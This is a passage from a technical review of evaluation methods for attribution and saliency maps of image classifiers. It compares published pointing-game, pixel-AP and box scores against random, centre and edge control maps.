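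Suppose one image has a target pixel at 1.0 and background pixels at 0.6 and 0. Another has target pixels at 1.0 and 0.5 and background pixels at 0.4 and 0. Each map ranks its own targets first, so each has an AP of 1. In the pooled ranking, the background pixel at 0.6 comes before the target pixel at 0.5, and the AP drops to

$$\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times\tfrac34=0.917$$

Pooling makes sense for applying one threshold to a whole collection of images. Averaging the per-image scores is better for checking whether each map is accurate for its own image.

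Pooling also gives more weight to large objects. Among images of the same size, a target of 20,000 pixels counts twenty times as much towards recall as one of 1,000. Mun (2024), in *Small Objects Matters in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, criticises mean IoU, a common segmentation score, for a similar reason. Mean IoU is calculated from pixel counts added up over the entire dataset, so two predictions that miss the same number of pixels can get the same score, even if one misses only the edge of a large object and the other misses several small objects completely.

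The pooled score depends on how the tester scales each map. Min-max normalisation sets a map's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1, while max normalisation only divides by the highest value. Both preserve the order of pixels within an image, so they cannot change a per-image AP, but they can change the order of pixels from different images. In Choe and colleagues' results on the bird photographs with a VGG network, hide-and-seek scored 4.2 points below CAM with min-max normalisation and 0.9 points above it with max normalisation. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) points out that the field has no standard way to normalise these maps.

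The spacing of the thresholds can also affect the score. The evaluation code from Choe and colleagues takes maps with values between 0 and 1, and its example command uses thresholds 0.01 apart, so all pixels with values between two adjacent thresholds are added at the same time. Gradient maps tend to have a few high peaks and very low values elsewhere, so coarse steps could lose the ranking of most of their pixels. Computing AP directly from the sorted values avoids this.

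### Negative values

Maps from LRP and integrated gradients can contain negative values. Kuturin and colleagues rank the signed values, which puts evidence against the class at the bottom. Ranking by absolute value can move that evidence to the top, as using absolute values can in the pointing game. If the lowest pixel in map A had a value of −20 instead of 1, the signed ranking would not change. Ranked by absolute value, that background pixel would come first, the targets would fall to 3rd, 4th and 6th, and the AP would drop from 0.589 to 0.444.

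Signed values are the natural choice for finding what supports a class, and absolute values for finding what affects its score in either direction. The plain gradient map already takes the absolute value at each pixel, so only the second option is available. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) combines relevance rank accuracy with Dual-Polarity Precision, which measures the location of supporting evidence and counter-evidence together.

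Min-max scaling can also cause problems for signed maps. It changes the most negative value to 0, which gives neutral pixels a positive value. The ranking stays the same, but every neutral background pixel now adds to the total in relevance mass.

### Coarse maps, crops and missing values

Enlarging a coarse map can create ties, which affect pixel AP as well as the pointing game. If each cell becomes a block of equal values, a target that fills half of one cell can score at most 0.5, because the other half of the cell is tied with it. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells, breaks most of these ties but cannot add detail missing from the grid. Kuturin and colleagues used it to enlarge their 24 by 24 maps. They also scored maps on the original grid, counting a cell as part of the target if the mask covered at least half of it. One of their maps scored 0.478 on pixels and 0.476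 on cells. They kept targets smaller than a cell in a separate group.

The enlarged map must also line up with the part of the photograph the model received. Kuturin and colleagues' detector receives only a square crop from the middle of each photograph, but their code at first stretched the map over the full frame. Correcting the error raised the pixel AP of the random maps from 0.131 to 0.175 on their full set of 368 photographs, because the edits fill a larger share of the crop than of the whole frame. One of their own methods rose from 0.398 to 0.489.

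Some images have no target, for example when the crop cuts it away. Calculating recall then means dividing by zero, so the AP is undefined. Kuturin and colleagues leave such images out of the average, because a default score of 1 would give every map a perfect score regardless of what it highlighted. In a pooled score, such an image would add only background pixels, which could lower the precision but not raise it. Choe and colleagues faced a related problem with OpenImages, a large photograph collection whose outlines miss many objects. They marked regions for the scoring to ignore, so that a map would not lose points for highlighting an unlabelled object.

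A map can also be empty, meaning that it has no positive values. Its relevance mass is then undefined, though it may still be possible to rank its pixels. Leaving out empty maps can make a method's average depend on very few images. In Kuturin and colleagues' test, RISE returned a map for all 200 photographs, but only five maps had any positive values, and its pixel AP of 0.459 came from those five. The researchers therefore also report a stricter average, which gives a zero to every empty or invalid map and to every edited photograph that the detector fails to flag. The detector flagged 75 of the 200, and under this rule the random maps' pixel AP fell from 0.170 to 0.060. The stricter average measures the detector and the map together, so its chance level is no longer the share of the image area that the targets cover.

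## Random, centre and edge maps as controls

The random, centre and edge maps are all made without using the model, but they draw on different information. A random map uses none, so its score depends only on how large the targets are. A centre map uses where in the frame the dataset's targets tend to lie, and an edge map uses the content of each image. If an attribution method scores well above the random map but level with the centre map, its whole lead over chance could come from where the targets tend to lie.

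A control is only comparable with attribution maps if it goes through the same crop, grid, enlargement and tie rule. Even then, an error in the shared code can affect the control and the attribution maps differently. When Kuturin and colleagues corrected the placement of their maps, the centre map's pixel AP fell only from 0.497 to 0.491. The centre map had scored 0.10 higher than the best of their own methods before the correction, but the two were level afterwards.

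### Random maps

A random map usually assigns each pixel or grid cell an independent random number between 0 and 1. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a benchmark of small synthetic images, uses numbers between −1 and 1 instead, so the noise includes negative values, as many attribution maps do.

Kuturin and colleagues fix the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that the noise is reproducible. If the program restarts the generator for each image, every image gets the same noise map, with its peak in the same place. The pointing game then tests the same arbitrary point in every image, but pixel AP and relevance mass hardly change because they use the whole map.

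Their results look as if this happened. The random maps scored only 0.075 in the pointing game, far below their relevance mass of 0.168, although both scores have the same chance level. With 200 independent peaks and a chance rate of 0.168, the standard error would be about 0.026, so 0.075 is more than three standard errors below chance. Deriving a separate seed from each image's file name would avoid the problem and keep the noise reproducible. For the pointing game, a tester can instead calculate the chance rate directly from the masks.

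### Centre maps and the width of the blob

A centre map is usually a Gaussian blob. At distance $r$ from the middle of the image, its value is

$$C(r)=\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

where $s$ sets the width. Researchers have chosen quite different widths. Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022), in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, use a 224 by 224 map with $s$ equal to a quarter of its side, or 56 pixels. Kuturin and colleagues use a setting of 0.35, apparently also a fraction of the side. Choe and colleagues set $s$ to 1 without giving a unit, and note that the choice does not affect PxAP or their box score.

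In principle, the width $s$ of the centre map does not affect PxAP. For any $s$, pixels closer to the centre get higher values, so changing $s$ does not change the ranking. The pointing game and per-image pixel AP therefore give the same result for every width. So does the pooled score when all images have the same size, because each image gets an identical copy of the map.

The computer must still be able to store the values. If $s$ were 1 pixel, double-precision arithmetic would round everything more than about 39 pixels from the middle to zero, and roughly nine-tenths of a 224 by 224 map would be tied. The blob's shape also matters, because an ellipse ranks pixels differently from a circle. *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (Schauerte and Stiefelhagen, 2015) uses separate horizontal and vertical widths that depend on the size of the image, which gives an ellipse on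 a wide photograph.

Box scores can depend on the width because they need a threshold. Cole and colleagues point out that every width would produce the same centred boxes if the threshold could take any value. But they search 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, so each width gives a different set of boxes.

The effect is easy to calculate. A threshold $\tau$ selects a disc of radius

$$r=s\sqrt{2\ln(1/\tau)}$$

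With $s=5$ pixels, the lowest threshold above zero is about 0.001, which gives a box 38 pixels wide. The next threshold is zero, which selects the whole image, so this control can't produce a box between 38 and 224 pixels wide, and many objects need one. With $s=56$, the same thresholds give almost every possible centred square. A very wide blob also works, because min-max normalisation stretches its nearly equal values over the full range from 0 to 1.

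The centre map from Cole and colleagues scored 53.4 on ImageNet, while the one from Choe and colleagues scored 48.9 under the same box score. The width may be part of the reason, but Cole and colleagues did not publish a comparison of widths.

### Edge maps

The Sobel filter estimates how quickly brightness changes at each pixel. It multiplies the pixel's 3 by 3 neighbourhood by a grid of weights and adds up the results. The weights for horizontal change are

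$$G_x=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and those for vertical change, $G_y$, are the same grid turned on its side. The edge map combines the two results, $g_x$ and $g_y$, into one magnitude:

$$E=\sqrt{g_x^2+g_y^2}$$

Kuturin and colleagues then average the magnitudes over the cells of a coarser 24 by 24 grid, a step they call area pooling. Each cell covers 14 by 14 pixels of the detector's input. Without pooling, the map would consist mostly of thin outlines, with low values inside any smooth object, and its highest point could be a single glint.

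Pooling also makes the edge map rank fine texture well above a single clean outline. In a cell with one sharp vertical boundary between black (0) and white (1), the filter gives 4 in the two columns of pixels beside the boundary and 0 elsewhere, an average of 0.57. In a cell filled with stripes two pixels wide, it gives 4 everywhere. The map should therefore do well when a patterned object lies on a plain table, and badly when a plain object lies on gravel.

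Clark and colleagues use two further controls that depend on the image. One is the Laplace filter, another edge detector, which estimates the second derivative of brightness instead of the first. The other is the image itself with its negative values set to zero, so that it marks the brighter pixels. The image itself is a useful comparison for integrated gradients, whose maps can reproduce patterns from the image when the baseline is zero, as it is here.

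An edge map can benefit from the subject's position without using it directly. A photographer who puts the subject in the middle will usually focus on it too, so the sharpest detail is there. A tester could combine edges and position by multiplying an edge map by a centre map. Schauerte and Stiefelhagen did something similar when they added a centre Gaussian to two algorithms that find the most noticeable object in a photograph but don't explain a classifier. This improved most of the algorithms' scores by roughly 5%. They also found that one of the algorithms already favoured the centre because of its formula, although its designers had not mentioned this.

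### The best map that ignores the image

A centre map is a guess about where targets lie, but a tester with enough masks can measure this directly. The tester scales all the images to the same size and computes the occupancy $q(u)$, the share of images whose target covers pixel $u$.

In the pointing game, a map that always peaks at $u$ scores $q(u)$, the share of images whose target covers $u$. The best fixed point is therefore wherever $q$ is highest. A random point scores the average of $q$ over the frame, which equals the average area share of the targets. If the game allows a 15-pixel tolerance, the tester enlarges the targets before computing $q$. If the game averages scores by class, the tester computes $q$ for each class and averages the results.

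A similar argument works for pixel AP. A fixed map selects the same set of pixels $A$ in each of $n$ images, so its pooled precision is

$$\text{PxPrec}(A)=\frac{\sum_i|A\cap T_i|}{n|A|}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{u\in A}q(u)$$

where $T_i$ is the target in image $i$. Precision is just the average occupancy of the selected pixels. For a selection of $k$ pixels, it is highest when $A$ contains the $k$ pixels with the highest $q$. Ranking pixels by $q$ therefore gives the best pooled precision at every selected area. It also gives the best recall, since recall divides the same count of target pixels by a fixed total.

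The same ranking gives the highest PxAP that any fixed map can reach. To see this, take two pixels at ranks $k$ and $k+1$ with occupancies $a>b$, and let $S$ be the total occupancy of the pixels ranked above them. Putting $a$ before $b$ instead of after it raises PxAP by an amount proportional to

$$(a-b)(S+a+b)\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right)$$

which is positive whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. Repeated swaps of this kind turn any other ranking into the ranking by $q$, and none of them lowers the score.

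For new images from the same source, $q(u)$ is the probability that a target covers pixel $u$. Ranking pixels by $q$ maximises the expected pooled precision at every selected area. Averaging AP over images instead gives small targets more weight, and ranking by $q$ is then not guaranteed to be the best.

This invented example has ten photographs, each divided into nine cells. The values of $q$ are chosen to resemble those for photographs of people standing slightly below the middle of the frame.

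| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Centre | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bottom | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The chance rate is 0.30, the average of the nine values. The scores of the three controls follow from the table. In the centre map, the four cells next to the middle are tied, and so are the four corners.

| Control | Pointing game | Pooled pixel AP |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise for each image | 0.30 | about 0.30 |
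| Centre map | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Map of $q$ | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The map of $q$ beats the centre map by 0.10 in the pointing game and by 0.19 in pixel AP. The centre map ranks a good cell first, but then ranks the top middle cell, which is almost always background, the same as the bottom middle one.

The width of a centre map affects its relevance mass because the average relevance mass of a fixed map is an average of the occupancy $q$, weighted by the map's values. A wide blob spreads the weights over the frame, so it scores closer to the chance rate, while a very narrow blob scores close to the value of $q$ at the middle. The highest-scoring fixed map puts its entire value on one pixel where $q$ is highest.

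In the comparison by Kuturin and colleagues, the centre map had a relevance mass of 0.216, below the 0.287 of occlusion, the best attribution method on that score. But it scored 0.560 in the pointing game, so a blob narrow enough to put nearly all its value at the middle would have had a relevance mass of about 0.560 too. Sharpening an attribution map also moves its relevance mass towards its pointing game score. Comparing maps by relevance mass is therefore only fair when they are similarly concentrated.

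To use $q$ as a control, the tester has to estimate it from masks outside the test set. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) did this for chest X-rays. They averaged the training and validation masks from 2,133 X-rays that showed a pneumothorax, air around a collapsed lung, and used the average as the map for every test image. They did the same with boxes from 5,411 X-rays that showed pneumonia. The average masks matched or beat most of the eight attribution methods they tested.

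An average mask suits X-rays better than a Gaussian does, because the middle of a frontal chest X-ray shows the spine and heart, with the lungs on either side. With enough masks, it is the strongest control based only on position. Unlike a centre map, it needs location labels. An average of 20 masks will reproduce accidents of the sample, and it will contain many ties because each pixel can take only 21 values.

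The average mask is used as a control to measure how much of a score position alone can produce. It is computed from masks, which the classifier behind an attribution method never saw. That advantage would be unfair if the two were compared as ways of finding disease, but it doesn't matter for a control.

### Why targets lie near the middle

Some of the centre's advantage comes from geometry alone. An object more than half the frame's width and more than half its height must cover the middle if it lies entirely inside the frame. The centre also has an advantage with smaller objects. A box with sides 30% as long as the frame's covers 9% of the area, but if it is placed at random inside the frame, it covers the middle 18% of the time.

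Photographers add to this by putting their subjects in the middle. Schauerte and Stiefelhagen measured the effect on 1,000 web photographs with outlined objects. The objects' centres averaged (0.502, 0.502), where (0.5, 0.5) is the exact middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 in each direction. They were spread evenly in all directions around the middle and became less common further away.

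A rough calculation shows how much this helps a centre map. If the two coordinates are independent and normally distributed with that spread, a box half the photograph's width and height covers the middle about 83% of the time, though it fills only 25% of the area. A box a fifth of the photograph's width and height covers the middle about 25% of the time and fills 4% of the area. The centre map scores lower on small objects but beats chance by a larger factor.

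The choice of photographs also affects how centred the targets are. The 1,000 images came from a collection that researchers had selected from more than 60,000 because each showed a distinct object, so objects in ordinary snapshots may be less centred. Cole and colleagues removed photographs from their wildlife dataset that contained several animals of the labelled species or in which the animal's box was under 32 pixels on either side. Cropping photographs to a central square also removes some off-centre targets.

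Eye-movement researchers faced a similar problem earlier. Tatler's *The central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2007) reported that people tend to look at the middle of a picture even when its visual features are concentrated elsewhere. This made models of where people look hard to judge, since a model could score well just by predicting that people look at the centre. Borji, Sihite and Itti's *Quantifying the relative influence of photographer bias and viewing strategy* (2011) compared 30 such models on three sets of images and found that a plain Gaussian blob at the centre outperformed many of them.

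Viewers' habits and photographers' habits can both cause centre bias, and the two are hard to separate. Tseng, Carmi and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying center bias of observers in free viewing of dynamic natural scenes*, recorded 17 people watching 40 video clips and found that their central bias was closely related to how centrally the interesting things had been filmed. *Salient objects dominate the central fixation bias when orienting toward images* suggests two reasons why this differs from Tatler's result. People may watch video differently from still pictures, or the ratings of what was interesting may have reflected whole objects rather than simple features such as contrast. Only the photographers' habits matter for attribution maps, because the target masks mark where objects are, not where people look.

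### Beating the strongest control

An attribution method should have to beat the strongest control, not just the random one. In the invented example, a method that scored 0.55 in the pointing game would be far above the chance score of 0.30 but below the 0.60 that a fixed point in the middle would score.

Kuturin and colleagues apply this rule, which they credit to earlier work, including that of Choe and colleagues. They subtract the control's score from the method's score on each image and average the differences. Comparing scores image by image removes much of the variation between easy and hard images. They then recompute the average on 2,000 random resamplings of the data to get a 95% interval, and the method passes only if the whole interval is above zero. Where they can, they resample whole scenes, because their 368 edited photographs come from only 217 backgrounds and treating every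 photograph as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

The strongest control can change with the score and the sample. In the pointing game, Kuturin and colleagues' centre map beat the edge map by two photographs in a run of 100, but the edge map did better in larger runs from the same collection. A stricter version of the rule requires the method to beat each control separately, so there is no need to pick the strongest. Adding controls then doesn't raise the risk of passing a method by luck, because a method that isn't really better than one of the controls would still have to beat that control in the test.

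A map that peaks at the centre can also be correct. If a dog sits in the middle of the photograph and the classifier relies on the dog, a faithful map will look much like a centre map. On a dataset of such photographs, a method could fail the rule even if all its maps were right. Kuturin and colleagues therefore treat a failure as a lack of evidence for the method, not as proof that its maps are uninformative.

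The pointing game score can't distinguish a map that follows the classifier from a fixed blob when both land on the target. Suppose the centre point hits the target in 60 of 100 photographs. One method hits the target in the same 60, while another hits it in 40 of those and 20 of the rest. Both methods score 60%, but the centre point could have produced only the first result. The second method's 20 extra hits are some evidence that it responds to the image, although an edge map might have found those targets too.

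## Centre maps against attribution methods

When Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game in 2016, they scored the centre point of every image as a control alongside six attribution methods. The centre point scored 69.5% on PASCAL. One method, LRP, scored lower, at 68.1% with the CNN-S network.

| Map | Network | PASCAL, all (%) | PASCAL, difficult (%) | COCO, all (%) | COCO, difficult (%) |
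|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre point | none | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | CNN-S | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| LRP | GoogleNet | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Deconvolution | GoogleNet | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Plain gradient | GoogleNet | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Excitation backprop | GoogleNet | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| CAM | GoogleNet | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | GoogleNet | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

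LRP's maps for CNN-S also lost to the centre point on PASCAL's difficult subset, but they beat it by 4.8 points on COCO. So the maps contained some information about where objects were, but on PASCAL the centre of the image was a better guess. With GoogleNet, LRP beat the centre point on PASCAL too, though only by 3.3 points.

Fong and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019 with VGG-16, which the 2016 comparison also used, and the newer ResNet-50. This table gives their scores on all images.

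| Map | PASCAL, VGG-16 (%) | PASCAL, ResNet-50 (%) | COCO, VGG-16 (%) | COCO, ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre point | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 | 68.6 | 30.7 | 30.0 |
| Plain gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 | 77.2 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| Excitation backprop | 77.1 | 84.4 | 39.8 | 49.6 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
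| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations (their own method) | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Deconvolution scored below the centre point on PASCAL with both networks, but about two points above it on the difficult subset and two to three points above it on COCO. In 2016 it had beaten the centre point on PASCAL by 6 points with VGG-16, so the result depends on the implementation.

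The centre point's scores also help to explain why deconvolution lost 8 points between the two papers. They depend only on the images, the target masks and the scoring code, and none of the four moved by more than 0.2 points. The scoring was therefore almost certainly the same in both papers, so deconvolution's loss must come from its maps.

Grad-CAM led the centre point on PASCAL by 17.0 points with VGG-16 and by 20.8 with ResNet-50. A preference for the middle of the image cannot produce leads this large. The size of the lead depends on both the method and the network. Moving from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 raised excitation backprop's lead from 7.5 to 14.8 points but reduced the plain gradient's from 6.7 to 2.7.

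### Why COCO and the difficult subset separate methods better

Every method in both tables beats the centre point on COCO. COCO's objects are smaller, and its targets are outlines instead of boxes, so the centre of the image falls inside a target less often.

COCO also limits the score of any map that ignores the class. Such a map has the same highest point for every class in an image, and because objects' outlines rarely overlap, that point can usually lie on only one object. Zhang and colleagues computed about 116,000 maps for 40,137 images, so such a map could hit only about 35% of the targets, even if its highest point always lay on an object. The 15-pixel tolerance and the averaging by class shift this limit a little.

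The centre point's 27.7% is not far below the limit. Deconvolution, whose maps hardly change between classes, scored between 35.7% and 38.6% with the three networks of 2016. Contrastive excitation backprop reached 53.8% with GoogleNet, well above what a map could plausibly score without responding to the class. The limit is weaker on PASCAL because boxes overlap more than outlines do. When a person rides a horse, for example, one point can lie in both boxes.

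The difficult subset widens the gaps in a less interesting way. To see this, divide each method's lead over the centre point by the largest lead it could have had:

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{centre}}{100-\text{centre}}$$

For the GoogleNet maps on PASCAL, this gives:

| Method | Lead, all images (points) | Lead, difficult (points) | Share of possible lead, all | Share of possible lead, difficult |
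|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 3.3 | 7.6 | 11% | 13% |
| Deconvolution | 4.8 | 6.8 | 16% | 12% |
| Plain gradient | 9.8 | 18.8 | 32% | 33% |
| Excitation backprop | 9.8 | 17.8 | 32% | 31% |
| CAM | 11.3 | 19.3 | 37% | 34% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 15.6 | 29.7 | 51% | 52% |

Most of the leads nearly double on the difficult subset, but the shares hardly change. The subset mainly removes easy targets, which both the centre point and the attribution methods tend to hit. The larger leads are easier to distinguish from sampling error, although the subset also has fewer images.

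The centre point still has an advantage on the subset. It scores 42.6% on PASCAL, while a random point would score below 25% without the tolerance.

Beating the centre point on COCO is a fairly weak test of an attribution method. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) passed it with a method that looks for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score. On about 20,000 COCO examples, the method also beat the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, and beat Grad-CAM on the difficult subset. It was not expected to be particularly competitive, because the smallest such region may be only part of the object or a cue in the background. Fong and colleagues later described the method as uncompetitive in the pointing game.

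### A fixed box on ImageNet

ImageNet photographs often show one large object near the middle, so a fixed box in the centre can often locate it. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) trained a second network to predict the parts of an image that a classifier relies on. It compared boxes drawn from these predictions with a centred rectangle covering half the image. The rectangle located objects better than two attribution methods from earlier papers.

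Half the image is a very good size for such a rectangle. A predicted box normally counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. If the true box contains the rectangle and fills a share $a$ of the image, the IoU is

$$\frac{0.5}{a}\ge 0.5$$

because $a$ cannot exceed 1. If the true box lies inside the rectangle, the IoU is $a/0.5$, which is high enough once the object's box fills a quarter of the image. The rectangle is therefore correct for every true box that contains it, and for every box inside it that covers at least 25% of the frame.

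The two methods that did worse than the rectangle were most likely LRP and CAM. In Zhang and colleagues' box test on ImageNet, they had errors of 57.8% and 48.1%, while the plain gradient, deconvolution and ordinary excitation backprop all had errors below 42%. The trained masks did much better than the rectangle, with an error of 36.7% using ResNet-50, close to the 34.3% of a VGG system trained on boxes.

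### Equal tuning for every method

These comparisons mostly used each method as its designers had set it up. Choe and colleagues instead tuned all the methods the same way. They divided each of three datasets into a large part with only class labels, a small part with boxes or masks, and a test part. The small part had 10 images per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB's bird photographs, and 25 for OpenImages.

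For each combination of six localisation methods, three networks and three datasets, the study trained classifiers with 30 random choices of settings and kept the settings whose maps scored best on the small labelled part of the dataset. To save time on ImageNet, the search used only a tenth of the training images. In total, it took about 9,000 GPU hours.

The table gives averages over the three networks. The ImageNet column uses the box score MaxBoxAccV2, and the other two columns use mean pixel average precision. The few-shot model is a separate network trained directly on the small labelled part.

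| Map | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Few-shot model | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |

CAM outscored the centre map by 13.5 points on ImageNet, 14.9 on CUB and 13.8 on OpenImages. The five later methods that build on CAM also outscored the centre map. The only tuned method that scored below it was GC-Net, which predicts a shape such as a rectangle or ellipse instead of a map. GC-Net averaged 52.5 on ImageNet but scored 48.3 with the Inception network, just below the centre map.

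CAM's lead depends on tuning. On CUB, many randomly chosen settings scored below the centre map. With ResNet-50 and random settings, CAM had a box score of 45.0, compared with 54.4 for the centre map. Some of these low scores come from the very wide search. The learning rate ranged from 0.00001, at which the network hardly trains, to 1, at which training always breaks down.

Choe and colleagues suggest two further reasons. Most of the birds are near the middle of the photograph, which helps the centre map. Every photograph also contains a bird, so the classifier doesn't need to distinguish birds from other things and may use only the parts that differ between species.

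This limits how far CAM's lead applies to explanation, because someone explaining an existing classifier cannot retrain it 30 times and keep the version whose maps fit the objects best. The 14-point lead was measured on classifiers that Choe and colleagues had selected for localisation, and the CUB result suggests that CAM could have a much smaller lead, or none, on other classifiers.

### SmoothGrad on OpenImages

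Choe and colleagues also scored gradient-based maps on OpenImages, using the same classifiers as for CAM. The plain gradient averaged 54.8, guided backpropagation 54.2 and integrated gradients 57.5. All three lie between the centre map's 46.7 and CAM's 60.5. SmoothGrad did worse:

| Map | VGG | Inception | ResNet-50 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
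| SmoothGrad with the plain gradient | 49.1 | 48.3 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| SmoothGrad with guided backpropagation | 43.2 | 47.8 | 43.7 | 44.9 |

The published average for SmoothGrad with the plain gradient is 44.4, but its three scores average 45.7. The paper's text gives 49.6, which would put the method above the centre map. If the individual scores are right, both versions of SmoothGrad average slightly below the centre map.

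That is weak evidence against SmoothGrad in general, because the plain-gradient version falls below the centre map only with ResNet-50. The evidence that SmoothGrad made localisation worse here is stronger, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation scored 6 to 14 points higher without it on all three networks.

Blurring may make the gradient maps favour the centre. Choe and colleagues blurred them heavily, with a kernel size of 127 for images 224 pixels wide, because heavier blurring scored better on the labelled images. If their code treats the area outside an image as zero, blurred values fall towards the border, and even a flat map becomes a blob that peaks in the middle. The blur would then add a mild centre prior to every gradient map.

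### Does a centre prior explain the scores?

Kuturin and colleagues write that weakly supervised localisation was "largely explained by a centre prior", citing the conference version of Choe and colleagues' paper. The figures above support this claim only in a limited sense. They come from the longer journal version, which revised the box score.

The centre map's average of 50.5 is 78% of CAM's 64.5. The claim is right if "explained" means that a map made without using the image could get most of CAM's score. But a random map would also get part of that score, because large objects are easy to hit anywhere. Choe and colleagues' table has no random map, so we cannot use it to separate the effect of position from the effect of size.

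The centre prior does not account for CAM's 14-point lead over the centre map. With max normalisation instead of min-max, CAM's average rises to 65.7 and the centre map's does not change, so the lead grows only slightly, to 15.2 points.

Choe and colleagues gave reasons why the apparent progress of the methods after CAM was not real, but a centre prior was not one of them. Their results are still a good reason to compare saliency maps with a centre map instead of random noise.

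The size of CAM's lead also depends on the dataset and on how the tester builds the control. Cole and colleagues compared methods on four datasets with ResNet-50, using pixel average precision on OpenImages and the box score on the other three. One of the datasets, iNatLoc500, is their own collection of wildlife photographs covering 500 species.

| Map | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | iNatLoc500 |
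|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 53.4 | 56.8 | 46.0 | 42.8 |
| CAM | 63.7 | 63.0 | 58.5 | 60.2 |
| Few-shot segmentation model | 68.7 | 89.4 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Few-shot detector | 70.4 | 95.4 | not tested | 83.6 |

On ImageNet, CAM scores 10.3 points higher than the centre map of Cole and colleagues. They took the CAM score of 63.7 from Choe and colleagues, whose own centre map scored lower, so CAM leads that map by 14.8 points.

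On CUB with ResNet-50, CAM leads the centre map by 10.7 points in Choe and colleagues' pixel average precision but by only 6.2 in Cole and colleagues' box score. ADL, a later method that hides the most distinctive part of the object during training, leads the centre map by just 1.6 points in the box score. A centred disc is the wrong shape for a bird, but this lowers only its pixel score, because a box around the disc can still match the box around the bird quite well.

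CAM has its largest lead over the centre map on iNatLoc500, at 17.4 points. Cole and colleagues conclude from the centre map's low score that this is a more challenging dataset. Their few-shot detector scored 83.6 on iNatLoc500 and 70.4 on ImageNet, which suggests that the animals are harder to find by guessing the middle of the image, but not especially hard to find for a model trained on some bounding boxes.

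Cole and colleagues also trained the classifier to recognise broader groups of animals instead of single species, while keeping the test photographs the same. This raised CAM's score by up to 5.1 points. The centre map stays the same when the classifier changes, so all of the gain comes from the classifier and its maps. With the broadest labels, the phyla, the score fell again although the classifier was very accurate. Cole and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on general features of the scene, such as land or water.

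### Training on a few labelled images

The few-shot models in both tables are a way to test whether the location labels that researchers use for tuning would be more useful for training. Choe and colleagues trained a network to predict which pixels belong to the object. For ImageNet and CUB, they counted every pixel inside a bounding box as part of the object. They used a fifth of the labelled images to choose the network's settings, then trained it on all the labelled images.

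The few-shot model beat CAM by 3.2 points on ImageNet, 14.2 on CUB and 5.9 on OpenImages. One labelled image per class was enough to beat CAM on CUB and OpenImages, and three were enough on ImageNet. CUB is an easy case because its 200 classes are all bird species, so one image per class gives the model 200 examples of the same kind of object.

If the goal is to find objects and even a few bounding boxes are available, it is probably better to train a model on them than to use them to tune CAM.

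The few-shot model does not use the classifier whose maps it is compared with, so its outputs are control maps, though far stronger ones than a blob. They contain no information about what that classifier uses, yet they have the highest average score on all three datasets. Near the top of the scale, a higher localisation score therefore need not mean a better explanation.

The centre map is a better minimum standard for attribution methods than the few-shot model, because beating it only requires a map to respond to where things are in the particular image. The few-shot model is an unfair standard because it learned to outline whole objects, and a correct map of a classifier that recognises a bird by its beak should not outline the whole bird.

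### Phrases in captions

In a caption task the target changes with the wording, so a map that ignores the words should do badly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Flickr30k Entities, a set of captioned photographs with boxes for each noun phrase, such as "a man" or "a red hat". They trained a classifier on about 6 million stock photographs with about 18,000 different tags, and averaged the maps for the words in each phrase to get the phrase's map.

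To turn a map into boxes, they used MCG, a program that proposes 500 candidate segments for each image. They ranked the segments by how much of the map's value fell inside them, with a penalty for large areas. As a baseline, they kept MCG's own ranking, which doesn't depend on the phrase or the classifier. This baseline serves as a control, although it favours likely object segments instead of the centre.

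| Ranking of the segments | First guess correct, all phrases (%) | First guess correct, small targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MCG's own ranking | 10.7 | 7.7 |
| CAM | 21.7 | 6.5 |
| Plain gradient | 24.3 | 7.6 |
| Deconvolution | 21.5 | 11.3 |
| LRP | 24.3 | 11.8 |
| Excitation backprop | 28.5 | 15.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 26.2 | 21.2 |

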